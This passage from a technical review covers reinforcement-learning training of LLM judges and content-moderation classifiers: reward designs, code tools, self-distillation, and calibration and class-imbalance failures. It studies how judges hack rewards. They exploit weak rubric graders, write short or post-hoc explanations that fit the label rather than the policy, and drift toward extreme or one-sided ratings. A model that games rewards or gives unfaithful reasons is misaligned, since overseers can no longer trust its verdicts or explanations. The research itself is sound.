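If the labels include scores, the reward can use them. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *JudgeLRM*, trained Qwen2.5 models on 100,000 pairs in which GPT-4 had scored both answers from 1 to 10. Their reward adds up four terms:

- **Format:** 1 for correctly marked reasoning and scores, −0.5 for scores outside the scale, −1 for severe errors.
- **Order:** 2 if the judge's scores put the two answers in the same order as the reference scores, −1.5 otherwise.
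- **Closeness:** 1 for matching both scores exactly, or 0.6 if the order is right and the two errors add up to 2 or less.
- **Gap:** 0.2 if the order is right and the judge's scores are at least as far apart as the reference scores.

If the reference scores are 8 and 5, some possible outputs would earn the following.

| Judge's scores | Format | Order | Closeness | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
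| 8 and 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| 9 and 4 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 3.8 |
| 7 and 6 | 1 | 2 | 0.6 | 0 | 3.6 |
| 10 and 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 5 and 8 | 1 | −1.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |

Order has the largest effect on the reward, since getting it wrong lowers the reward by 3.5 points before the other terms are counted. The scores in the second and third rows are equally far from the reference scores, but the judge receives a higher reward for exaggerating the difference than for understating it.

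The closeness and gap terms raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 70.36 to 75.05 on PandaLM, a benchmark of about 1,000 comparisons labelled by people. Adding a small bonus for longer reasoning lowered the score to 71.34.

However, rewarding the gap can make a judge worse. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tested a reward based on the margin between two scores, with Chen and colleagues' design in mind. With this reward, their 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge's score fell from 85.3 to 82.0 on RewardBench, a widely used set of about 3,000 pairs. They also noticed that judges drifted towards extreme scores during training, and switched to a three-point scale for how much better the winner is.

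Findings differ on whether rewarding format helps. The Meta team found no benefit, while Huang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter judge scored 90.5 on RewardBench with a format penalty and 79.4 without one. The benefit probably depends on how often the starting model breaks the format.

Adding rewards together creates another problem, because the term that varies most within a group has the most influence on the advantage. If format scores vary more than correctness in a group, the judge mainly learns formatting from that group. *AdaGuard* (October 2026), a paper on judges that check answers against safety policies, avoids this with a method called GDPO, which normalises each reward separately within the group before adding them. Each term then has equal weight whatever its original scale.

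### Letting the judge run code

Some verdicts depend on facts that language models are bad at working out by reading alone, such as how many times a letter appears in a text. In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a judge, TIR-Judge, that can write a short Python program, see its output and continue reasoning. It can do this up to three times per judgment.

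In one example, a user asks for a letter to a friend, written in all capitals and containing the letter O at least 40 times. An untrained Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters counted 23 in the first answer and 20 in the second, yet picked the second for having more. TIR-Judge ran a program that counted 58 and 60. The program also showed that the second answer was not all in capitals, so TIR-Judge correctly picked the first.

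The reward multiplies its parts instead of adding them:

$$R = R_c \times (0.1 + 0.9\,g),$$

where $R_c$ is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 otherwise, and $g$ is 1 only if the format is right and any code runs without errors. A correct verdict with broken code earns 0.1. A wrong verdict earns 0 however tidy it is, so the judge can't collect reward for formatting alone. For chat and safety items, $g$ also requires the judge to use no code, which discourages pointless calls. The team excluded items where all eight verdicts were right or all were wrong. They also left the program's printed output out of the loss, so that the judge would not learn to predict it.

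Before reinforcement learning, access to code did little to help the judge. On PPE Correctness, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 65.5 without code and 65.7 with it when comparing pairs of answers. When it scored single answers, code lowered its result from 61.1 to 56.7. After reinforcement learning, the model with code scored 75.7 on pairs and 70.3 on single answers.

Those last figures come from a version trained without a teacher, which alternated between reinforcement learning and fine-tuning on its own best judgments. A second version started from about 10,000 judgments by Gemini 2.5 Flash and scored slightly higher on single answers (71.0) but lower on pairs (73.0). In a comparison on identical data, judges with code did better on reasoning and precise instructions, while judges without it did slightly better on chat and safety.

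### Credit inside the reasoning

With a match reward, GRPO gives every token in a judgment the same advantage. That seems acceptable for a maths problem, where the criterion is obvious and the judge's work is to apply it. For a short story, the verdict may depend on whether the judge decides to look for originality or for factual accuracy. The judge can make that decision in a single word, which gets no more credit than any other word.

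Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, use a kind of information that match rewards ignore. Annotators who compare two answers often write a sentence or two about why they chose one. The method, published in September, runs one model in two roles. The student sees the item and writes a judgment. The teacher is the same model with the annotator's rationale added to its prompt. It writes nothing, but at each position in the student's text it assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

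$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid s_t, z)\big),$$

where $s_t$ is everything up to position $t$, $z$ is the rationale and $T$ is the number of tokens. Only the student's side changes in an update. The student never sees the rationale, so the finished judge doesn't need one.

Much of this signal comes from passages that name or define a criterion, where a match reward is least useful. In a sample of 102 judgments, these passages made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the total loss.

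The rationale can narrow or widen the teacher's choice of what comes next. After "difficult to read", the teacher put nearly all its probability on "Readability" as the next criterion. In the story example, the student gave "Originality" a probability of 0.83, but the rationale focused on verifiable details and led the teacher to spread its probability over alternatives such as "Correctness" and "Fidelity". Hong and colleagues suspect that the narrowing cases teach the student to memorise particular words, so they train only on the 30% of positions where the rationale widens the teacher's choice most.

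The study compared judges built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters. The baseline used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, with a match reward.

| Category | Match reward | Self-distillation, all positions | Self-distillation, selected positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (RM-Bench) | 74.07 | 76.74 | 80.53 |
| Factuality (RewardBench 2) | 71.79 | 78.53 | 79.16 |
| Maths (RM-Bench) | 95.59 | 94.45 | 95.63 |
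| Maths (RewardBench 2) | 87.43 | 81.42 | 84.15 |
| Safety (RewardBench 2) | 92.44 | 87.33 | 88.44 |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.31 | 80.17 | 82.50 |

Self-distillation does better than the baseline where the choice of criterion matters and worse on some objective categories. Without position selection, it has no overall advantage at this size. The selection rule also matters. Dropping 70% of positions at random gave an average of 79.55. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the self-distilled judges learn from human explanations that the baseline never receives, and part of the gain may come from that extra information.

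*JudgePanel* gives partial credit for the reasoning without using rationales. Its judge writes an imaginary panel discussion in which several speakers give verdicts, argue and reach a conclusion. A correct conclusion gets a reward of 1. A wrong one gets 0.7 if most speakers were right just before it, 0.5 if most were right only at the start, and 0.3 if at least one was right. Eight wrong conclusions can therefore get different rewards, so the judge can learn from a group that would be useless under a match reward.

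### Gains over supervised fine-tuning

Three of these studies used the same starting models to train judges with fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned two versions, one with written reasoning and one without, and the table shows the better one.

| Study | Starting model | Test | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | PandaLM (F1) | 66.10 | 72.12 |
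| Chen and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | PandaLM (F1) | 67.98 | 75.05 |
| Huang and colleagues | Llama 3, 8 billion | RewardBench | 74.8 | 84.1 |
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | RewardBench | 83.5 | 85.3 |
| *JudgePanel* | Qwen3, 14 billion | RewardBench | 89.53 | 91.33 |
| *JudgePanel* | Qwen3, 14 billion | RM-Bench | 83.77 | 87.54 |

The gains range from about 2 to 9 points, and the last two rows show what reinforcement learning adds on top of fine-tuning. Chen and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning helps most where judging takes reasoning. Across five subject areas in PandaLM, its advantage over fine-tuning rose with the share of questions that needed reasoning. The fit is close ($R^2 = 0.95$) but is based on only five data points.

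On data like the training set, the advantage can nearly disappear. Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter judge agreed with GPT-4's labels on 83.72% of held-out pairs, compared with 83.58% for the fine-tuned version. The advantage can also fail to carry over to other benchmarks. When *JudgePanel* tested the 7-billion-parameter judge on RewardBench, it scored 76.28, below the 78.81 of the general model it was trained from. It also did slightly worse than that model on two other benchmarks and slightly better on one.

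The usual argument for reinforcement learning is that it helps models generalise, whereas fine-tuning leads them to memorise. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) points out that the evidence for this comes from very different set-ups, some of which used short training or gave the model no long reasoning to imitate. The fine-tuned baselines for judges vary just as much. Huang and colleagues' Llama judge scored 74.8 after fine-tuning on judgments with reasoning and 54.6 after fine-tuning on verdicts alone, so the measured gain from reinforcement learning could be 9 points or 30, depending on the baseline.

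An ordinary reward model is a stronger baseline. On the same data and the same Llama model, a Bradley-Terry classifier with no written reasoning scored 83.9, almost level with the reasoning judge's 84.1. With Qwen2.5, the classifier scored 77.3 and the reasoning judge 85.3. When Huang and colleagues split another dataset by label quality, the classifier matched or beat the reasoning judge on the cleaner half but scored below chance on the noisier half, where the reasoning judge still did fairly well.

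The choice of algorithm and the way rewards are combined also affect the result. Huang and colleagues' Llama judge reached only 73.2 with PPO, less than fine-tuning achieved. PPO is an older algorithm that trains a second network to predict rewards. In *JudgePanel*, standard GRPO with fixed weights on its four rewards lowered the fine-tuned judge's RewardBench score from 89.53 to 87.45. The improvement to 91.33 required normalising each reward separately and changing the weights during training. Format compliance stopped improving after about 50 steps, and the changing weights favoured the rewards that were still below target.

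Reinforcement learning also takes more computing power than fine-tuning. *Beyond Correctness* (August 2026), a study of biomedical judges that follows the Meta team's recipe, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model for three passes over its data on a single A100 GPU. One pass of reinforcement learning used eight H100s, which are faster. But the fine-tuning relied on about 48,000 judgments written by a teacher model, while the reinforcement learning used about 27,000 labelled pairs and no written judgments.

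## Shortcuts a judge learns from rewards for correct verdicts

A match reward ignores the judge's reasoning, and the most detailed account of how this affects a judge comes from content moderation. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained models at Meta to decide whether content breaks the company's policies.

Such a model is a pointwise judge with only two verdicts, violation and no violation. Its prompt contains the policy and the content, sometimes with images, and may also include an account's name, bio, country, follower count and recent posts. The model works through the policy step by step, then fills in a short form with an answer for each step and a conclusion. The team used GRPO to train two Qwen models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on three tasks from Meta's production data, which are named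 only Task1, Task2 and Task3 in the paper.

Human experts supplied the labels, so a biased AI labeller can't have caused the failure. The team introduced AI feedback later, when it added a reward for the judge's reasoning.

### Shorter reasoning and fewer visible errors

When the model was rewarded for the final label, its performance soon plateaued and its explanations shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50. By the end of training, it wrote a few nearly empty phrases followed by "True" or "False".

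The team used Gemini 2.5 Pro and a specialised hallucination detector to check the reasoning against the policy, and the measured rate of factual errors fell over the same period. This rate can fall without the model becoming more accurate, because a shorter explanation makes fewer claims. If 5% of a model's factual statements are wrong throughout training, an explanation with ten statements has about a 40% chance of containing an error, while one with two statements has about a 10% chance. Liu, Lu and colleagues concluded that the model's understanding of the policy had not improved, and that it increasingly wrote explanations to fit the label.

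Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026), working with Netflix data, saw the same collapse. In *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, they trained models on four yes-or-no tasks, such as recognising sensitive queries. After about 70 steps, the responses of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model shortened sharply. On the query task, they went from about 300 tokens to 170, and macro-F1 (the F1 score averaged over the classes) fell from 0.805 to 0.749. They think the model improved faster by guessing than by reasoning, so training favoured guessing. Two variants of GRPO that treat length differently barely helped, scoring 0.758 and 0.762. A Mistral model improved under the same training, from 0.724 to 0.765.

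Training can also lengthen a judge's reasoning. The judge in *J4R* (2025), trained on pairs of answers to maths and logic questions, ended up writing nearly 50% more. Shorter reasoning can also do little harm. In *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025), a model that produces a final answer from several candidates quickly dropped its reasoning, and a version trained without any did only slightly worse. Length probably depends on how much the reasoning helps with the verdict, and it helps a lot when the judge has to solve a maths problem first.

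### Right verdicts for worse reasons

Reasoning can also get worse in ways that a word count misses. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, split experts' written reasons for preferring an answer into separate points, then measured how many of those points appeared in a judge's list of reasons. In one example, a user wanted adverts of at most 100 characters. OpenAI's o3-mini correctly chose the second answer, partly because that answer's heading said "Under 100 Characters", whereas the experts had counted the characters.

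Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of recovered points from 25% to 21%. A judge trained with an additional reward for its reasons reached 37%, although the two judges received almost the same reward for their verdicts. After verdict-only training, 62% of the judge's listed reasons praised one answer without comparing it to the other, up from 18%. The judge seems to have picked a winner first and then looked for reasons to praise it.

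The effect varies between models. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a correct verdict came with unsound reasons. For a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge, verdict-only training raised this rate from 40.0% to 46.9%, while accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.5%. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the rate barely changed (45.8% to 44.6%). Gemini 3 Pro prepared the reference reasons and checked the judge's reasons against them, so some of the "unsound" reasons may have been valid ones that Gemini hadn't listed.

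### Starting from a base model or a fine-tuned one

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning changes which fault appears. When Liu, Lu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model, it followed instructions less and less well, and its reasoning became unstructured or went off topic. When they fine-tuned the model first, its reasoning was stable, but it made more factual errors, in well-organised explanations that supported the label but weren't faithful to the policy. This second fault seems worse for anyone reviewing the decisions, because a plausible false explanation is harder to spot than rambling text.

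The base model did well on the labels themselves. Reinforcement learning alone on a few hundred examples often matched fine-tuning on tens of thousands. Adding reinforcement learning to a model fine-tuned on thousands of examples raised recall at 90% precision (the share of violations caught when 90% of flagged items are real violations) by 5 to 15 points. The gain shrank with more fine-tuning data, apparently because the model's outputs had become too uniform for it to explore alternatives.

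That success may depend on having only two labels. *Adapting Reinforcement Learning with Chain-of-Thought Supervision for Explainable Detection* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to classify memes. On a two-class hateful-meme dataset, reinforcement learning from the base model reached a macro-F1 of 0.75, compared with 0.78 to 0.79 after fine-tuning. On a four-class dataset of Arabic propaganda memes, it reached 0.33, compared with 0.56 to 0.58. Accuracy on the four-class task was only about two points lower, so the model probably got the common classes right and missed the rare ones.

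### Training on the items that divide the model

Liu, Lu and colleagues reduced the data further with what they call disagreement filtering. They sampled six judgments per item from an untrained Qwen3 8B and classed an item as easy if all six were right, hard if none were, and a disagreement otherwise. They then trained on different subsets of Task1.

| Training items | Number | Area under precision-recall curve | F1 |
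|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement | 61 | 0.90 | 0.88 (0.86–0.89) |
| Easy | 566 | 0.80 | 0.79 (0.77–0.81) |
| Disagreement and easy | 601 | 0.84 | 0.86 (0.84–0.87) |
| All | 677 | 0.85 | 0.87 (0.86–0.89) |

Training on the 61 disagreement items worked as well as training on the full set. This is consistent with GRPO getting no signal from groups of sampled answers that are all right or all wrong. The paper also says that removing hard items consistently helps, but in its table the score was slightly lower without them. The reported counts are also slightly inconsistent, with 76 hard items and a total of 703 across the three categories of items.

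*GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026), a moderation model for text, images, video and audio, uses the same filter before reinforcement learning. When a model supplies the labels, an item that the judge gets wrong six times out of six may have a bad label or reveal a blind spot in the judge. Dropping the item removes any bad label but leaves any blind spot uncorrected.

### Why the final probability says so little

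A moderation system usually needs a score as well as a verdict, so that the operator can choose how cautious to be. The probability the model gives to the "violation" label is a poor score if the model reasons before answering. When the reasoning ends with "this breaks the second rule, so the answer is true", the label copies that conclusion, and its probability is close to 1 however doubtful the case was. That probability leaves out the uncertainty over which line of reasoning the model would write, because it is computed after the reasoning is written.

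In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) stopped a Llama model after each token of its reasoning and measured how the label's probability changed. In one case, the probability the model gave to a harmless input being unsafe rose from 9% to 99%. The model had not been trained with reinforcement learning for the task, so writing out reasoning is enough to push the probabilities towards 0% or 100%.

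On a longer scale, a judge's distribution over possible ratings also narrows when it writes an explanation first. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o rate answers from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of its rating distribution averaged about 0.8 points without an explanation and 0.3 with one. The mean of this distribution, or expected rating, can break ties between answers, but it adds less information when the judge has explained its reasoning first.

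When the judge is asked to write down a probability, group normalisation becomes another cause of overconfidence. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, rewarded models with the logarithm of the probability they gave the actual outcome, which should favour honest estimates. Suppose an event happens 70% of the time, and half of a model's sampled estimates are 0.6 and half 0.9. When the event happens, 0.9 earns 0.41 more than 0.6. When it doesn't, 0.9 earns 1.39 less. On average 0.9 earns less, since $0.7 \times 0.41 - 0.3 \times 1.39 = -0.13$. But dividing by each group's standard deviation makes the two gaps equal, so 0.9 comes out ahead because it earns more than 0.6 in 70% of cases.

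In one simulation, GRPO pushed every estimate to the lowest or highest value available. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.24, compared with 0.002 when GRPO did not divide by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. Accuracy was 75% in both cases, so checking only the verdicts would not have revealed the problem.

Polarised scores make it hard to choose a cut-off later. Suppose a judge flags 200 posts, all with probabilities above 0.99, and 150 of them are real violations. Precision is 75%. To reach 90% without losing any violations, the operator would have to raise the cut-off enough to drop 34 of the 50 false alarms. But the false alarms have the same scores as the violations, so a higher cut-off removes both. (A judge whose ratings nearly all fall on one side of the cut-off is a separate problem.)

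Chegini and colleagues tested a safety classifier fine-tuned from Llama 3. Reasoning raised its overall accuracy, but when they limited false alarms to 1% of safe items, the classifier caught 13.8% of unsafe items with reasoning and 40.0% without.

### Two ways to recover a usable score

One remedy is to sample several lines of reasoning and average the results. For a prompt $q$, reasoning $r$ and label $y$,

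$$P(y \mid q) = \mathbb{E}_{r}\big[P(y \mid r, q)\big].$$

If four samples score a violating post at 0.99, 0.98, 0.97 and 0.02, its average violation probability is 0.74, and it now ranks below a post that all four samples agree is a violation. On Task2, Liu, Lu and colleagues found that averaging four samples raised recall at 90% precision by 0.05 over a single deterministic judgment, and that averaging up to 32 gained nothing more. But a single random sample and an average of eight each gained 0.03, so the effect of averaging itself is small and hard to distinguish from noise.

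The other remedy had a much larger effect. The model reasons, gives a first decision, answers some narrower questions (such as whether the content contains a URL), and then gives a final decision. The score comes from the final decision. On Task3, this raised recall at 90% precision from 0.05 to 0.59 and the area under the precision-recall curve from 0.77 to 0.89.

It isn't obvious why this works, since the final decision comes after even more text that could give away the answer, which might make its probability more extreme. Perhaps the narrower answers sometimes conflict with the first decision, which would leave the model less certain in doubtful cases. The result is for one task and has no confidence interval, so a developer should test the method before relying on it.

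Combining judgments made with and without reasoning can also help. Chegini and colleagues tested the reasoning model QwQ-32B on questions about COVID-19. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it caught 70.6% of unsupported answers with reasoning and 26.6% without it. Averaging the two scores raised the detection rate to 79.2%.

### Rewarding the reasoning

These remedies repair the score but leave the reasoning as it is. To improve the reasoning, Liu, Lu and colleagues replaced the simple reward with an equally weighted sum of four parts:

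$$R = \tfrac14 R_{\text{acc}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{fmt}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{len}} + \tfrac14 R_{\text{rub}}.$$

The first three parts reward a correct label, the right output format and reasoning within a target range of lengths. The last part scores the reasoning against a rubric, using either a language model or human annotations. In a profile-matching task, for example, the grader checks whether the reasoning compares the two profile images correctly. The table shows results on Task1, with confidence intervals for F1.

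| Model | Reward | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | Label and format | 0.43 | 0.58 | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) |
| | + length | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) |
| | + length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | Label and format | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| | + length | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| | + length and rubric | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

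The intervals overlap, but both models improved by a similar amount, so chance is a less likely explanation. These F1 scores are far below the 0.87 in the filtering experiment, which used the same task and one of the same models. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the two tables aren't comparable.

The length reward did not improve Qwen3's F1 score, and the Netflix experiments suggest why it might fail. Dong and colleagues tried three versions of the reward. When every extra token earned reward, the model wrote gibberish up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and macro-F1 on the query task fell to 0.210. When the model lost reward for falling short of a target length, it wrote about 990 tokens, mostly coherent filler, and scored 0.760. When only correct verdicts earned the length bonus, it wrote about 980 tokens and scored 0.851. The last two versions produced responses of almost equal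 length, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

Meta's weighted sum gives credit for the other parts even when the verdict is wrong. If each part runs from 0 to 1, a wrong verdict with tidy, well-graded reasoning of the right length can earn 0.75, while a correct label alone earns 0.25. Other designs give the verdict priority. Wang, Liu and colleagues multiply the score for the reasons by the score for the verdict, so a wrong verdict earns nothing. This raised their 14-billion-parameter judge's average on two benchmarks from 76.8 to 82.9. Lai and colleagues reward a verdict only if it is correct and a second model approves the reasons, which lowered the rate of unsound reasons from 46.9% to 29.2%. *Judging the Justification* (2026) always ranks a correct judgment above a wrong one, and uses the quality of the reasons only to rank judgments that are both correct or both wrong.

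Dropping the verdict from the reward doesn't work either. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded only the judge's reasons, it gave verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

### What the rubric reward costs

A rubric score from a language model is a second AI judgment, and the judge in training can learn to exploit its mistakes. In the Meta study, the rubric score kept rising long after the reward for correct labels had levelled off. This could mean that the model was still learning about the task, as the team believes, or that it was learning to exploit the grader. The rise in F1 is better evidence of learning about the task, because F1 depends on the experts' labels and not on the grader. On Task3, where human annotations made it possible to check the rubric, the area under the precision-recall curve also rose, by 4%. However, developers hope to avoid paying for human annotation by using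 a model.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured how much a grader's errors can distort training. Their models answered medical and science questions instead of judging, but the reward worked in a similar way. At each checkpoint, the team took the rubric criteria that the grader had just begun to credit and measured the share that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it didn't rise and stayed between 15% and 28%.

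Both graders credited answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed things the answer hadn't said, or accepted text that was merely on topic. A grader that makes these mistakes might approve moderation reasoning that mentions both profile images without comparing them.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) makes a rubric harder to exploit by leaving out a random subset of its criteria at each training step, so that the rewarded criteria keep changing. It leaves out the same criteria for every answer to a prompt to keep the rewards comparable. The method needs little extra compute.

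A stronger grader also helps, but it costs more to run and has to read every sampled judgment. Liu, Lu and colleagues report that the grader's capacity limited how many judgments they could sample per item. That limit can hurt performance, since going from 8 samples to 64 on Task1 raised the model's score from 0.17 to 0.65.

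## When ratings collapse to one side of a cut-off

Better reasoning doesn't guarantee useful ratings. Suppose a judge rates the seriousness of complaints from 0 to 10, and the operator flags everything at 7 or above. If training leaves 98% of ratings below 7, for serious and trivial complaints alike, the cut-off no longer separates the two. If training leaves only two ratings, say 2 and 9, the judge may still sort complaints correctly, but moving the cut-off to 6 or 8 won't change which complaints are flagged. Both outcomes can be called "threshold collapse".

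The term isn't established, and related effects go by several names. *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026) uses "saturation" for a judge's scores piling up near 10 on a ten-point scale. *A time-series classification framework for individual-level absenteeism prediction under severe class imbalance* (2026) calls it "majority class collapse" when a classifier predicts that every employee will turn up for work. Bin Safi (2026), in *The Missing Compliance Class*, uses "adjacent-class collapse" for graders moving most of one category into its neighbour. Yuan, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *SEVA*, describe "advantage collapse", a different problem in which the rewards within a group become nearly equal and the training signal disappears.

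### When serious items are rare

Suppose a judge rates 1,000 items, 100 of them serious, and receives a reward of 1 each time it puts an item on the same side of the cut-off as the reference label. A judge that rates everything low receives 900, because it is right about all the harmless items. A judge that catches 80% of the serious items and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones receives 80 + 765 = 845, which is less than the judge that catches no serious items.

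| Judge | Serious items flagged | Harmless items passed | Score on this mix | Score with classes weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rates everything low | 0% | 100% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Separates the items | 80% | 85% | 0.845 | 0.825 |

The better judge loses because most of its flags are wrong. It flags 80 serious items and 135 harmless ones, so a flag is right only 37% of the time. If a share $\pi$ of items is serious, and the judge flags a share $h$ of the serious items and $f$ of the harmless ones, it beats rating everything low only if

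$$\pi h > (1-\pi) f.$$

When 10% of items are serious, $h$ must be more than nine times $f$. Here it is 5.3 times $f$, which would be enough only if at least 16% of items were serious.

But under this reward, rating everything low is the best strategy only when the judge can't find any group of items that are more likely serious than not. If 30 of the serious items are unmistakable, the judge scores highest, at 0.93, by flagging those 30 and passing the rest.

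Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a near-collapse of this kind in *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a stronger model's reasoning, then trained it using GRPO, with a reward of 1 for the right class and −1 for a wrong one. One task was to predict from a discharge summary whether a patient would be readmitted to hospital. The true readmission rate was 22%, but after training the model predicted readmission in only 6% of cases.

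Balancing the classes prevented this collapse. For each class, the team drew candidate items separately, sampled eight judgments per item, and dropped any item whose eight judgments all earned the same reward. They then filled that class's quota from the remaining items. The table gives macro-F1 on all three of their tasks.

| Task | Smallest class | Before reinforcement learning | After, unbalanced | After, balanced |
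|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract clauses (three classes) | 11% | 0.817 | 0.857 | 0.851 |
| Paper acceptance | 37% | 0.821 | 0.823 | 0.825 |
| Hospital readmission | 22% | 0.620 | 0.586 | 0.652 |

The rarity of a class evidently did not cause the near-collapse by itself, because the contract task had a rarer class and did slightly better without balancing. Readmission was by far the hardest task, and even the balanced model averaged only 64% accuracy over its two classes. If it was about that accurate on each class, only a third of its readmission predictions were right, so a reward for plain accuracy would discourage most of them. The near-collapse also raised one measure of explanation quality from 0.057 to 0.080, because predictions of "no readmission" are easier to support from the record.

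A developer using GRPO has to balance the classes through sampling, as this team did. Paying more for verdicts on serious items would not work, because group normalisation cancels the extra pay. The absenteeism paper takes another approach, for an ordinary classifier, with the loss

$$-\tfrac12\log(\text{accuracy on class 1}\times\text{accuracy on class 2}).$$

As the accuracy on either class approaches zero, the logarithm becomes steep and that class dominates the gradient. The accuracies must be computed over a whole batch, whereas a match reward scores one verdict at a time.

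Balancing also commits the developer to a view of how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. When 10% of items are serious, weighting the classes equally treats a miss as nine times as bad. That may be right for a safety screen, but the operator should expect many false alarms. The judge in the first table would still be wrong in 63% of its flags.

### When only one kind of error costs anything

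A developer who worries mostly about missed dangers might penalise under-rating and leave over-rating free. With a rating $v$ and a reference label $y$, such a reward is

$$R = -\max(0,\ y - v).$$

A rating of 10 can never be below the label, so it always earns 0, the highest reward. Suppose a judge assigns equal probability to labels of 3, 6 and 8. A rating of 3 earns −2.67 on average, a rating of 6 earns −0.67, and any rating of 8 or more earns 0, so working out which label is right can't increase the judge's reward.

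Penalising only under-rating makes ratings drift above the cut-off, though not necessarily all the way to 10. Once all the sampled ratings for an item reach its label, they earn the same reward and the item stops affecting training. But items with high labels keep pushing ratings up, and no item pushes them down. Because the model uses the same weights for every item, ratings also rise for items whose labels are 2 or 3. A developer who tracks only misses would see steady improvement. Penalising only over-rating makes ratings drift below the cut-off instead, since a rating of 0 is never penalised.

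### When the reward depends only on the side

Even with balanced classes and a penalty for both kinds of error, a reward that depends only on the side of the cut-off doesn't distinguish between ratings on the same side. With a cut-off of 7, the judge gets the same reward for rating a serious item 7 or 10, so the reward doesn't train it to reserve 10 for the worst cases.

Training may also favour one rating over the others on the same side. In a basic policy gradient, the average push on the internal score of rating $k$ is

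$$\pi_k\,(r_k - \bar r),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the rating's current probability, $r_k$ its reward and $\bar r$ the average reward. Say a judge gives a serious item a 10 with probability 0.5, a 7 with probability 0.2 and something below 7 otherwise. The average reward is 0.7, so the push is $0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.15$ on the 10 and $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ on the 7. Both ratings are right, but the more common one gains faster. When the low ratings have disappeared, the average reward is 1 and the pushes stop, with most of the probability on 10. If the same thing happens on the other side, the judge ends up using two ratings.

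*Binarization Flattens the Score Space* (Cole, 2026) describes the same loss of information for answering models that a fixed judge marks pass or fail on several criteria. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores and the position of the cut-off leaves every verdict unchanged. With a cut-off of 5, scores of 4 and 6 give the same verdicts as scores of 1 and 9. A third grade, such as "partially met", adds a second fixed point on the scale, which is enough to rule out any stretching around the cut-off if the scores are normally distributed.

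Cole checked this by artificially stretching the scores on seven criteria in two sets of maths and science answers. None of the 14 stretches was visible in the pass/fail verdicts. With three grades, a statistical test on 1,024 answers would detect each stretch of 1.5 times at least 96.5% of the time, if the tester knew both score distributions. Real training didn't produce a change that stayed exactly invisible, so the result concerns what a pass/fail reward permits, not what usually happens. Three grades don't remove the problem for judges, since a judge that learns from them could settle on three ratings.

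### Why a collapsed judge stays collapsed

More training is unlikely to fix this. Flagging a serious item still earns more than passing it, but the judge can learn this only from flags it writes. If it flags serious items 0.1% of the time, a group of eight judgments contains a flag less than 1% of the time. In every other group the rewards tie and the update is zero. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) describes the same problem in models that always give one wrong answer. A slightly higher chance of the right answer would raise the expected reward, but the model never samples that answer, so it stays on a plateau.

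The KL penalty ought to pull the judge back towards its starting model. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, worked out why it may not. They studied models that can decline to answer. A correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, and declining earns 0. A model that is right with probability $q$ earns on average

$$m(q) = q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

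by answering, so it should answer when $q$ exceeds $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. For $\lambda = 4.5$ that is about 0.82.

Now let the model answer with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $v$ is an internal score that started at $v_0$. If $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the two forces on $v$ are

$$\text{reward: } \sigma'(v)\,m(q), \qquad \text{KL penalty: } -\beta\,\sigma'(v)\,(v - v_0).$$

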